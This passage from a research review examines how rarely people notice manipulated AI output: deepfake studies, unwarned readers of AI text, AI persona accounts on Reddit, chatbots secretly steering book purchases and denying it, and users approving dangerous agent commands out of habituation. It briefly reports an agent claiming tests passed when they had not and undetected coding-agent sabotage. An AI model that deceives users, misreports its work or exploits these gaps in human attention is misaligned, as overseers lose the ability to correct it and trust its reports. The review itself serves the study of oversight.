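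An overseer may learn only after approving an output that it could have been manipulated. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) tested a similar situation in *Diverse Misinformation*. They told 2,016 people in the US that the study was about communication styles. Each person watched two ten-second clips and rated the speakers on traits such as tone and likability. The researchers revealed the study's true purpose only after these ratings, then explained what deepfakes are and asked whether the person in each clip was real.

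Participants were right 51% of the time. Of 4,032 viewings, 49% were of deepfakes, and viewers mistook the deepfake for a real video in 1,429 of them. These figures imply that participants called about 28% of deepfakes fake (the hit rate) and about 27% of real videos fake (the false alarm rate). By the time they became suspicious, it was too late to look for evidence.

Lovato and colleagues compare their 51% with the 66% that Groh and others had reported for people looking for deepfakes in the same collection of videos. The whole difference can't be credited to the warning, because the earlier participants had come to a website to test themselves and judged many more clips. People also miss some deepfakes in this collection even when they are looking for them. Groh and colleagues cite a study of 11 of its clips in which alerted viewers did no better than chance.

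Eye-tracking supports the idea that viewers who haven't been warned miss the evidence in the first place. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people watched 20 short videos to describe them, and then 20 different videos to say which were AI-generated. Google's Veo 3.1 generated half of the videos in each set. One generated video showed a balloon bursting beside an apparatus on which one stick turned into two. People describing the video mostly watched the balloon, while people looking for AI spread their gaze more widely and looked more at the sticks. In another generated video, a tennis ball changed colour, and those who failed to recognise the video as AI-generated had looked more at other parts of the scene.

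These are only examples, and everyone did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. But the examples suggest that a late question helps so little because a viewer who never looked at the sticks cannot remember that their number changed.

Asking viewers afterwards whether a video was altered works better when its flaws are hard to miss. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 people a seven-minute educational video about viruses and then asked whether it had been digitally altered. The answers date from 2023, and the fakes were simple even then. When both the face and the voice were synthetic, 54% said yes, compared with 14% for the untouched recording. Many others chose "I don't know", including 39% of those who watched the untouched version.

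However, people who saw the fully synthetic version rated its message's credibility at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.18 for the real recording. Trusting the message was not a mistake, since the information was accurate in both versions, but the result shows that people can believe a video is altered and still trust most of what it tells them.

### How well alerted viewers do today

*Warning* (2023), a study of synthetic speech by Mai, Bray and colleagues, opens with a bank manager in Hong Kong who took a call from what sounded like a company director he had spoken to before. The voice was a clone, and the manager transferred $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. He had no warning that the voice might be fake, but the 529 people in the experiment knew they were listening for synthetic speech. Those who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the synthetic clips and called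 32% of the genuine ones fake. Mai and colleagues list the participants' knowledge as a limitation, since people who know what a task is about are likely to be more attentive than people who pick up the phone.

The same limitation applies to experiments with newer generators. The largest is *Sure Enough to Share?* by Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026). In November 2025, they showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants knew from the start that they had to tell AI-generated videos from real ones, and they were right 62.5% of the time.

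Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people whether 36 clips were real or AI-generated, and their answers were 60% accurate. Viewers recognized 79% of the clips in which an AI system had animated a still image as fake, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also mistook real nature footage for AI slightly more than half the time. With only six clips for each technique, one unusually good or bad fake could change these figures considerably.

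| Experiment (all participants alerted) | Fake material | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Presidents with text-to-speech voices | 72% | 14% |
| Mai and colleagues | Synthetic speech | 73% | 32% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Clips from three video generators | 57% | 36% |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney clips | 62% | 37% |

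The table does not prove that people are getting worse at spotting fakes, because viewers of the presidential speeches had sound and knew how the speakers normally talk, while viewers of the newer clips had neither advantage. *Spotting fakes* (Holmes, Somoray and colleagues, 2025) found only 61% accuracy with older face-swap videos of strangers, even though participants knew that exactly half were deepfakes. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people reached 75.3% on a mixture of clips that included some conspicuous changes of visual style. For silent clips from current generators, alerted viewers seem to be right somewhat more than 60% of the time. The 40 viewers in the experiment by Shi and colleagues reached 66.4% when they were looking for AI.

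Viewers are also poor judges of their own performance. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the weakest quarter of participants got 45% of the clips right but felt 62% certain of their answers on average. The strongest quarter got 82% right but felt only 67% certain. An overseer who asks for a second opinion only when unsure would therefore miss many of the cases that need one.

Other recent experiments also alerted their participants. The instructions in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) explained that some clips might be fake, and *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) told viewers that some videos were AI-generated. In *Is this real?*, 1,901 students rated how real or fake each face looked. Even Liu and Ho's *Information priming for resilience* (2026), a pilot study of "priming" with 28 students, had no unalerted group. Its control group read an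 article about deepfake technology, and all participants judged whether items were authentic.

None of these experiments measured how often people suspect a video from a current generator when nobody has raised the subject. Shi and colleagues came closest by first asking participants only to describe AI-generated videos, but did not report how many descriptions mentioned AI. The noticing rates come from fakes that researchers and artists made in 2023 or earlier.

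The detection rate for unalerted viewers could be higher or lower with current videos. Better generators leave fewer visible flaws to raise suspicion, and a clip of a cat playing gives viewers little reason to question it. But more people now know that such videos exist, and if the results of Lewis and colleagues are a guide, that knowledge will also make people more suspicious of genuine videos. With the presidential speeches, unalerted viewers caught deepfakes at a little under half the rate of alerted viewers. As a rough guess, if the same ratio held for the videos that Xue and colleagues used, unalerted viewers would catch fewer than three in ten of them.

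## AI-written text read without a warning

Anyone can now have a chatbot write emails, exam answers and forum comments, which give readers as little reason for suspicion as the transcripts in the experiment by Groh and colleagues. Not every AI-written message is manipulated, but someone who signs a heartfelt, chatbot-written thank-you letter usually wants the recipient to credit them with effort they didn't make.

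### An email from Alex

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the scenario, Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a stranger applying to be a nanny, an applicant for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague commenting on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four emails, but the survey's title, "Social Perceptions in Interpersonal Communication", did not mention AI.

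One group read the email and went straight to rating Alex. The other three groups first read a short description of AI chatbots. The researchers then told one of these groups that Alex had written every word unaided, another that Alex had generated the whole email and changed nothing, and the last that it could be either. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into one score, where zero is roughly the average across all participants.

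Readers rated Alex lower when they knew Alex had used a chatbot. They gave a score of −0.94, compared with 0.39 from readers who knew Alex had written the text without one. One participant who knew about the chatbot would have found Alex "lazy and insincere". Readers who were told nothing about AI gave Alex 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.39. Readers who were told that Alex might have used a chatbot or written the text without one gave 0.13.

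### The probability behind a rating

Zhu and Molnar use a simple formula to turn these scores into probabilities. If readers are unsure who wrote a message, their impression of the sender should be an average of the two impressions they would have if they knew, weighted by how likely they think each case is:

impression when unsure = (probability of human × impression of known human writer) + (probability of AI × impression of known AI user)

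Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the formula can be rearranged:

probability of AI = (known human − unsure) / (known human − known AI)

For readers who heard that it could be either, this gives (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) = 0.26 / 1.33, or a little under 20%. Zhu and Molnar report 19.4%, using the unrounded scores. For readers who heard nothing, the same calculation gives (0.39 − 0.43) / 1.33, or about −3%, which is effectively zero because a probability can't be negative.

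| What readers knew about the email | Impression of Alex | Implied probability of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | 0% (by definition) |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 | 100% (by definition) |
| It could be either | 0.13 | 19.4% |
| Nothing | 0.43 | about 0% |

These readers knew roughly how common AI use is. When Zhu and Molnar asked them afterwards, participants estimated on average that 32% of Americans, and 25% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, used chatbots at least weekly to write or edit messages. Almost half of the participants (46%) had done so themselves in the previous two weeks. Yet those who had been told nothing about AI rated Alex as if people never used it to write messages.

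Some uninformed readers may have thought of AI even though the implied probability is zero. Within the margin of error, the uninformed group's true score could be up to 0.08 below the known human's. If every reader who thought of AI took 0.26 off Alex's score, as readers in the "could be either" group did on average, as many as three in ten could have thought of it. The experiment rules out that most of them did, but it does not give a precise rate. Participants also described their first impression of Alex in their own words, and counting how many mentioned AI would have given a better estimate. In the preprint, Zhu and Molnar scored these answers only for positive and negative words.

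The 19.4% is also open to doubt. Zhu and Molnar concede that readers may not average in this way, because wrongly accusing a friend of using AI can do more harm than wrongly trusting one. People may also prefer to think well of others. And a reader who learns that an email "could be entirely generated" may take this as a hint that it was, so part of the drop from 0.43 to 0.13 may come from new information rather than from attention.

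Zhu and Molnar's claim that even the "could be either" group's impressions were "overly positive" is hard to establish. The 46% who had used a chatbot for messages include people who did so only once or only to polish a sentence, while Alex had supposedly used one to generate everything. In late 2024, chatbots may well have written fewer than 19% of ordinary emails from start to finish.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers ran a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people. The new messages included a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The results were the same, and uninformed readers also assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published both experiments.

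Molnar was most surprised that people who often use AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's. Molnar adds in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day judged known AI users slightly less harshly. Their ratings would therefore be a slightly weaker measure of suspicion, but the difference is too small to hide much of it.

All of this concerns imaginary emails, where a wrong guess has no consequences for the reader. Molnar told Dolan that academics may be living in a bubble, because they now expect AI-written work and some have become overzealous in looking for it.

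### Exam answers from students who did not exist

A test at the University of Reading in the UK in summer 2023 found little overzealousness among markers. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers set up 33 fake student accounts and used them to submit 63 sets of exam answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The submissions were for take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. The researchers removed some reference lists and formatted the essays, but otherwise left GPT-4's answers unchanged. The markers graded these submissions along with 1,134 from real students and did not know about the test.

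Markers flagged four of the 63 for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. The other 59 (94%) went unflagged. On average, they earned grades about half a classification boundary, or roughly five percentage points, above those of real students.

The markers had more warning than the readers of Alex's email. In its guidance on spotting misconduct, the department had told them to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material from outside the course, and citations that did not support the claims. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and in later meetings virtually all the markers said they had known about the threat. But they had hundreds of scripts to read, with no reminder attached to any of them.

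Markers may also have suspected AI without flagging it. Scarfe and colleagues mention markers who had run exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones, but the university did not treat such comparisons as proof of misconduct. A marker who expected an accusation to fail might have said nothing. So 3% is the share of AI submissions that markers formally flagged as AI, and the share they suspected could be considerably higher. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate either, because it isn't known how many of the real students had used AI.

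The university's second check was unlikely to catch the AI submissions. A moderator reviewed all failing and flagged work, but only a random selection of the rest. Most of the AI submissions avoided this review because they received good grades.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments in these discussions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis by other researchers, counts 1,532 such comments.

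The Zurich team explained its method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content. For some posts, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. These personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and comments by ordinary users about 3%.

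Many of the comments were manipulated as well as AI-written. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers who believed these life stories gave the arguments more weight than they deserved.

According to the Zurich draft, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, but some may have suspected it. The forum's Rule 3 seems to normally bar users from accusing each other of being AI. When the moderators announced the experiment, they assured users that the rule did not prevent them from discussing the fake accounts under that announcement. A suspicious user could have complained privately to the moderators, and the draft does not explain how the researchers would have known. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they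 had commented on, because the posts later disappeared, and some of those posters may have suspected AI.

Fewer people may also have seen the comments than the totals suggest. 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reported that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other users without telling the account owners. Software therefore caught most of the accounts that no user had publicly called out, although it may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote. The silence on r/changemyview shows that hardly anyone was sure enough to accuse an account in public, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people had doubts.

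Elsewhere on Reddit, people do ask unprompted whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) collected threads from forums about dating and scams, with titles such as "Am I talking to bots?" and "What do you do when you suspect AI?". It searched specifically for such threads, so its collection can't show how common the suspicion is. But people on dating sites have often heard of scams and stand to lose money or dignity, which may be enough to make them consider the possibility. Some of them suspect a real person, as in the thread titled "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me".

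### Objections to the Reddit experiment

The Zurich researchers had not asked the posters or the moderators for permission. The moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it had ended, wrote that they would have refused. They also objected that the researchers had profiled users and changed their method partway through. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

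Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans on the forum, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the study did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts, which weakens its persuasion figures.

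The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but the university considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*.

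The researchers were right that nobody can measure unprompted suspicion after telling people what to suspect, but they could still have approached the moderators, or recruited volunteers under a neutral title, as Zhu and Molnar did. The moderators suggested OpenAI's approach, which was to test the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. That would not have worked for this purpose, because an archive can't show whether users would notice an AI among them.

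### Readers who know they should look

Early experiments suggested that readers would do badly even with a warning. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes work by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, who asked people to tell AI-written profiles from human ones on dating, accommodation and freelancing sites. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. They largely agreed with one another because they relied on the same misleading clues, such as taking an informal tone or a mention of family as a sign of a human author.

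Later work found that some readers do far better than this. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words, decide whether a human or an AI had written each one, and explain why. Half of the articles came from US newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half using the same headlines.

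Four of the freelancers never used language models, or did not use them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also called 52% of the human ones AI, so they could barely tell the two apart. Five others, who often used language models for writing or editing, caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled only about 3% of the human ones. These five later judged 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

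The weaker readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI writing. The experts knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they recognised formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that humans make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

The sample was only five people, and their accuracy varied. One of them caught an average of over 90% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 5 of 30 by OpenAI's newer o1-pro model, and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote when told to sound human. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Clues based on words that models use often also go out of date when developers release new models, and the newest model in this experiment dates from December 2024.

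Short conversations give readers less text to judge than articles do. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants chatted with a human and an AI at the same time and said which was which. Although they knew one of the two was an AI, they did no better than chance against three AI systems that had been given suitable instructions on how to behave, each of which passed as the human at least half the time.

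A direct question can also mislead readers. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. All the writers had used a chatbot, and most had submitted its text almost word for word. The judges had to choose one piece from each pair, so they could not give the correct answer, that AI had largely written both. Their choices favoured writers who had expected a scan by AI-detection software, but only by 54% to 46%. This small difference is uncertain, because Tabach treated the 1,999 choices as independent although they came from the same 251 judges and concerned 41 texts.

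### Skill without the question

Russell and colleagues found that frequent users of AI can be excellent at detecting AI-written text, while Zhu and Molnar found that frequent users are no more suspicious than anyone else. Both can be true if experience makes people better at judging whether AI wrote a text without making them more likely to consider the question.

However, the two studies looked at different people. Zhu and Molnar's heavy users had only reported using chatbots often, and many may have been less skilled than the professional writers and editors in Russell and colleagues' study. Ordinary users might overlook a word like "testament", but it may be enough to make someone who edits AI text every day wonder whether AI wrote the passage, just as a badly synchronised mouth can make a viewer wonder whether a video is fake.

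The two studies also required very different levels of attention. Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 per article and required them to explain each verdict in a paragraph. The Reading markers had to grade the argument, check it against the course and move on to the next script, and they rarely flagged AI text, whatever their skill at recognising it.

None of these experiments gave proven detectors AI-written text without telling them what to look for. Researchers could test this by hiring readers like Russell and colleagues' five experts to check AI-written articles for factual errors, then counting how many mention AI in their comments. Until someone does, an organisation that chooses experienced AI users as overseers has good reason to expect better answers when it asks them whether a text is AI-written, but little reason to expect them to raise the question themselves.

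## Steered chatbot answers and agents' actions

Being able to recognise AI-written text does not protect people who already know they are dealing with a chatbot or a coding agent. They have to ask why the chatbot recommends a certain product, or what the agent's next command will do.

### Steering book buyers

In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Each time a participant searched, the system secretly marked a random fifth of the books it found as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

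Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. A neutral chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's description for every book. A persuading chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books hard and never admit it. A labelled chatbot also pushed them, but its users learned beforehand that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each sponsored book. A subtle chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books without anyone noticing.

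Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the favoured books from a list of everything the shop had shown them.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Named books that were truly sponsored | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
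| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

(Salvi and colleagues averaged each column separately across the five models, so the catch rate can differ slightly from the product of the two columns before it.)

On the search page, 22.4% of users chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% that random choice would produce. The persuading chatbot almost tripled that rate. Even if everyone who noticed a bias chose a sponsored book, about 39% of this chatbot's users would still have chosen one without noticing the bias.

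The 80.1% score is generous because it counts only the books a person named. Someone who named one sponsored book and overlooked two others scored 100%. Some people may also have said yes without noticing any bias. About 11% said yes about the search page and the neutral chatbot, and the search users among them named sponsored books hardly more often than chance. But guessers would be right only 20% of the time, so for the average to reach 80%, at most a quarter of those who said yes about the persuading chatbot could have been guessing.

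The chatbot rarely made up facts, so a suspicious shopper would have found few false statements. It described sponsored books in glowing terms almost every time and wrote 67 more words about them on average. But how it described the other books best predicted shoppers' choices. Shoppers more often chose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them in a flat, perfunctory way. This is only a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation, but it suggests why checking facts would not have helped much.

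The subtle chatbot, which hid its sales pitch and had to keep its descriptions similar in length, persuaded far fewer people than the openly pushy one. But it still outperformed the neutral chatbot by about 14 percentage points, and its users reported bias about as rarely as people no one had tried to persuade.

### How the question shaped the answers

Like Clare's questionnaire, the question about bias may itself have made people think of steering. The share who thought of it while shopping, when the thought could still have changed their choice, may therefore be well below 22.3%.

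The word "bias" may have had the opposite effect. Everyone who used the labelled chatbot had heard that it would promote some products, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Another possible explanation is that many people do not call it bias when a shop openly promotes something. Some users of the persuading chatbot may likewise have recognised a sales pitch but reported no bias because they expect shops to promote products.

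Disclosure protected few people. Users of the labelled chatbot chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than users of the persuading chatbot. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a true drop of up to 15 points. Users of the labelled chatbot who reported bias were right 87.3% of the time. This is weak evidence that people who become suspicious after a warning can find the manipulation as well as people who become suspicious unaided, because the labels gave away the answer.

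Some participants minded the steering once they learned of it. They could swap their book for $1, and 37.6% of those who used the persuading chatbot first chose to keep it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, 32.4% kept it. Among search users, the share hardly changed. Most people had already taken the dollar before the reveal, so any regret they felt could not add to the drop.

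The experiment covered one short session with cheap books, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. People might be more careful when buying a laptop or choosing a pension. But a real advertiser would match products to customers, which would probably make the steering more effective and harder to notice.

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertisements to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also tested ways for users to avoid sponsored recommendations. The most effective was a short addition to the user's request, which made ten open models recommend the sponsored option 47 times less often on average. Users can therefore protect themselves with little effort, but they have a reason to do so only if it has occurred to them that the answer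 might be steered.

### Seeing the product but not the advertisement

A chatbot can also slip advertisements into answers that have nothing to do with shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this on 179 people, telling them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals, writing a story and drafting a cover letter. For about two-thirds of them, the chatbot put brand names and product links in its answers, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Half of this group also saw a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advertisement.

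Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored". This person assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the sites because they were popular, and did not consider that someone might have arranged it.

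Unlike most measures of suspicion, the chat logs do not depend on a survey question. Roughly 18 participants, about 15% of those who received advertisements, asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. Others may have been suspicious without saying so, and the "Sponsored" link probably prompted some of the 18. One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. A chatbot's answer is a poor way to check such a suspicion if it has been instructed to sell, although asking it is natural.

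People who used GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Each version had only about 30 users, so the size of this effect is uncertain. A few people mistook the product links for sources. Labelling the advertisements was not a reliable fix, because about half of the people shown the label never noticed it.

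People are much better at spotting an advertisement when it is out of place. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a chatbot named specific Amazon products in an answer about sleeping better, and participants overwhelmingly recognised this as manipulative advertising. They had not asked for products, and an unwanted sales pitch is, in Levine's terms, a trigger for suspicion. The book buyers had no such trigger, because they were in a bookshop and had asked for recommendations.

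### One dangerous command in a long session

An agent's user typically sees a series of commands and has to approve each one. In the experiment described at the start, Anthropic tried the same dangerous commands on paid testers and on its automated check. It also reports how often the two disagreed, and from this one can work out the full picture:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
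|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human review, often defended as a way to catch what software misses, added very little here. The check alone stopped 937 commands, and the check and the testers together would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the check allowed, compared with 14% of all commands. The commands that the check missed apparently looked harmless to people too.

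Tiredness cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the planted command early in a session. It may not fully explain why refusals declined later, either. If Anthropic did not choose the command's position at random, the testers who had reached fifty prompts may have been people who clicked through prompts faster from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). A quarter of interactive sessions begin with all prompts off.

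Yet users reject far more of the agent's plans than of its individual commands, which shows that they are clearly willing to say no, but not that they check plans for manipulation. Many rejections are probably just requests for something different, because a plan gives users a chance to discuss what they want. Once they have approved a plan, users may regard the individual commands as details. An agent that proposed a harmless plan and later departed from it would meet little resistance.

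Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. This gap is consistent with the experiment, but an AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to manual approval or the automated check, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of it.

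Harm hidden in an agent's work is no easier to catch. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) reports that 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

### Habituation

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening. People stop hearing a ticking clock and pay less attention to a browser warning the tenth time it appears, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes in its review of earlier research. Permission prompts share the features that make people ignore warnings. They look alike, interrupt work and nearly always turn out to be harmless.

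The best evidence from real work with agents comes from code review, in which a person decides whether to accept a proposed change to a program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of each reviewer's reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

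Reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was good. All the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. However, approval followed each person's experience more closely than the calendar date, which would be surprising if better agents were the whole explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

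Yu and colleagues put more weight on the comments. They argue that if reviewers had only gained justified trust, they would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. The reviewers whose approval rose most also had the largest drop in comments. But this is partly to be expected, because reviewers often comment to explain what they want changed, and they have less to explain when they approve. It is also reasonable to inspect a reliable colleague's work less closely. People did approve more with experience, but we cannot tell from the data how much of this is a mistake.

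Experience may also change how people oversee an agent. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to pay less attention to individual approval prompts and more to the work as a whole. This could help them notice manipulation that shows in the agent's overall behaviour, but not manipulation that can do its damage with one command.

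### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists also look for things that are rarely there. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people say whether a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, is present. People miss about 10% of targets when half of the images contain one, but 30% to 40% when targets are rare, even though the targets are just as visible. In one simulated baggage task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers.

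Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Their analysis separates sensitivity from criterion:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28.

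A screener who catches 90% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless bags has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. If weapons become rare and she begins to miss 35% of them while her sensitivity stays the same, her false alarm rate must have fallen to about 1.5% and her criterion must have risen to about 0.9. She can still tell weapons from harmless objects as well as before, but she now needs stronger evidence before she stops a bag.

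Caruso and colleagues found that, on average, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished.

Raising the criterion can be sensible. Among 1,000 bags with 10 weapons, the screener's old habits would produce 1 miss and 99 false alarms. With her new habits, she has 3 or 4 misses and about 15 false alarms, so she makes far fewer mistakes in total. The change is harmful only because a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search. An agent's user who approves nearly every prompt also makes few mistakes in total, but approving a manipulated action is much worse than needlessly checking a harmless one.

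Feedback makes the shift larger. People who are told after every image whether they were right mostly hear that they were right to report nothing, and they become even more reluctant to report a target. Users of agents get similar feedback, because nothing visibly goes wrong after most approvals, even if the command did harm.

Some of the misses may come from mind wandering rather than from how much evidence people want. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds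 wandered. In most of the analyses, the rarity of the targets explained little about the misses beyond what mind wandering already explained.

Dewis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, since two decades of research support one and their own models differed only slightly in how well they fitted the data. They also could not randomly assign people to mind-wander. The distinction still matters for oversight, because a reviewer who wants too much evidence might respond to a reminder of how serious a miss would be. A reviewer whose mind is wandering needs something that brings attention back to the screen, such as an occasional planted test item.

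Searchers in all these experiments know what they are looking for and have at least agreed to consider whether it is in each image, yet they still miss a third of the rare targets. An agent's user often has no target in mind. The low-prevalence effect therefore cannot explain why people never consider manipulation, but it suggests that even overseers who start out alert to manipulation will miss more of it if it is rare. How much more is uncertain, because most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images, and manipulated outputs may be far rarer.

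### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list it among several reasons people oversee agents badly. Another is complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely because it usually works. The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers to guard against automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether a person can do so at every decision.

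Unlike the truth-default, automation bias can also cause a failure at the second step, after the person has become suspicious. Someone with automation bias may be unsure whether an output is honest and still defer to the machine, as a driver might follow a navigation system down a road that looks wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues describe two shortcuts that experienced developers take with coding agents. They treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time and work well when the agent merely makes mistakes. They are weak against manipulation because the agent writes the plan and often runs the tests too. Jason Lemkin's agent had reported that tests passed when they had not.

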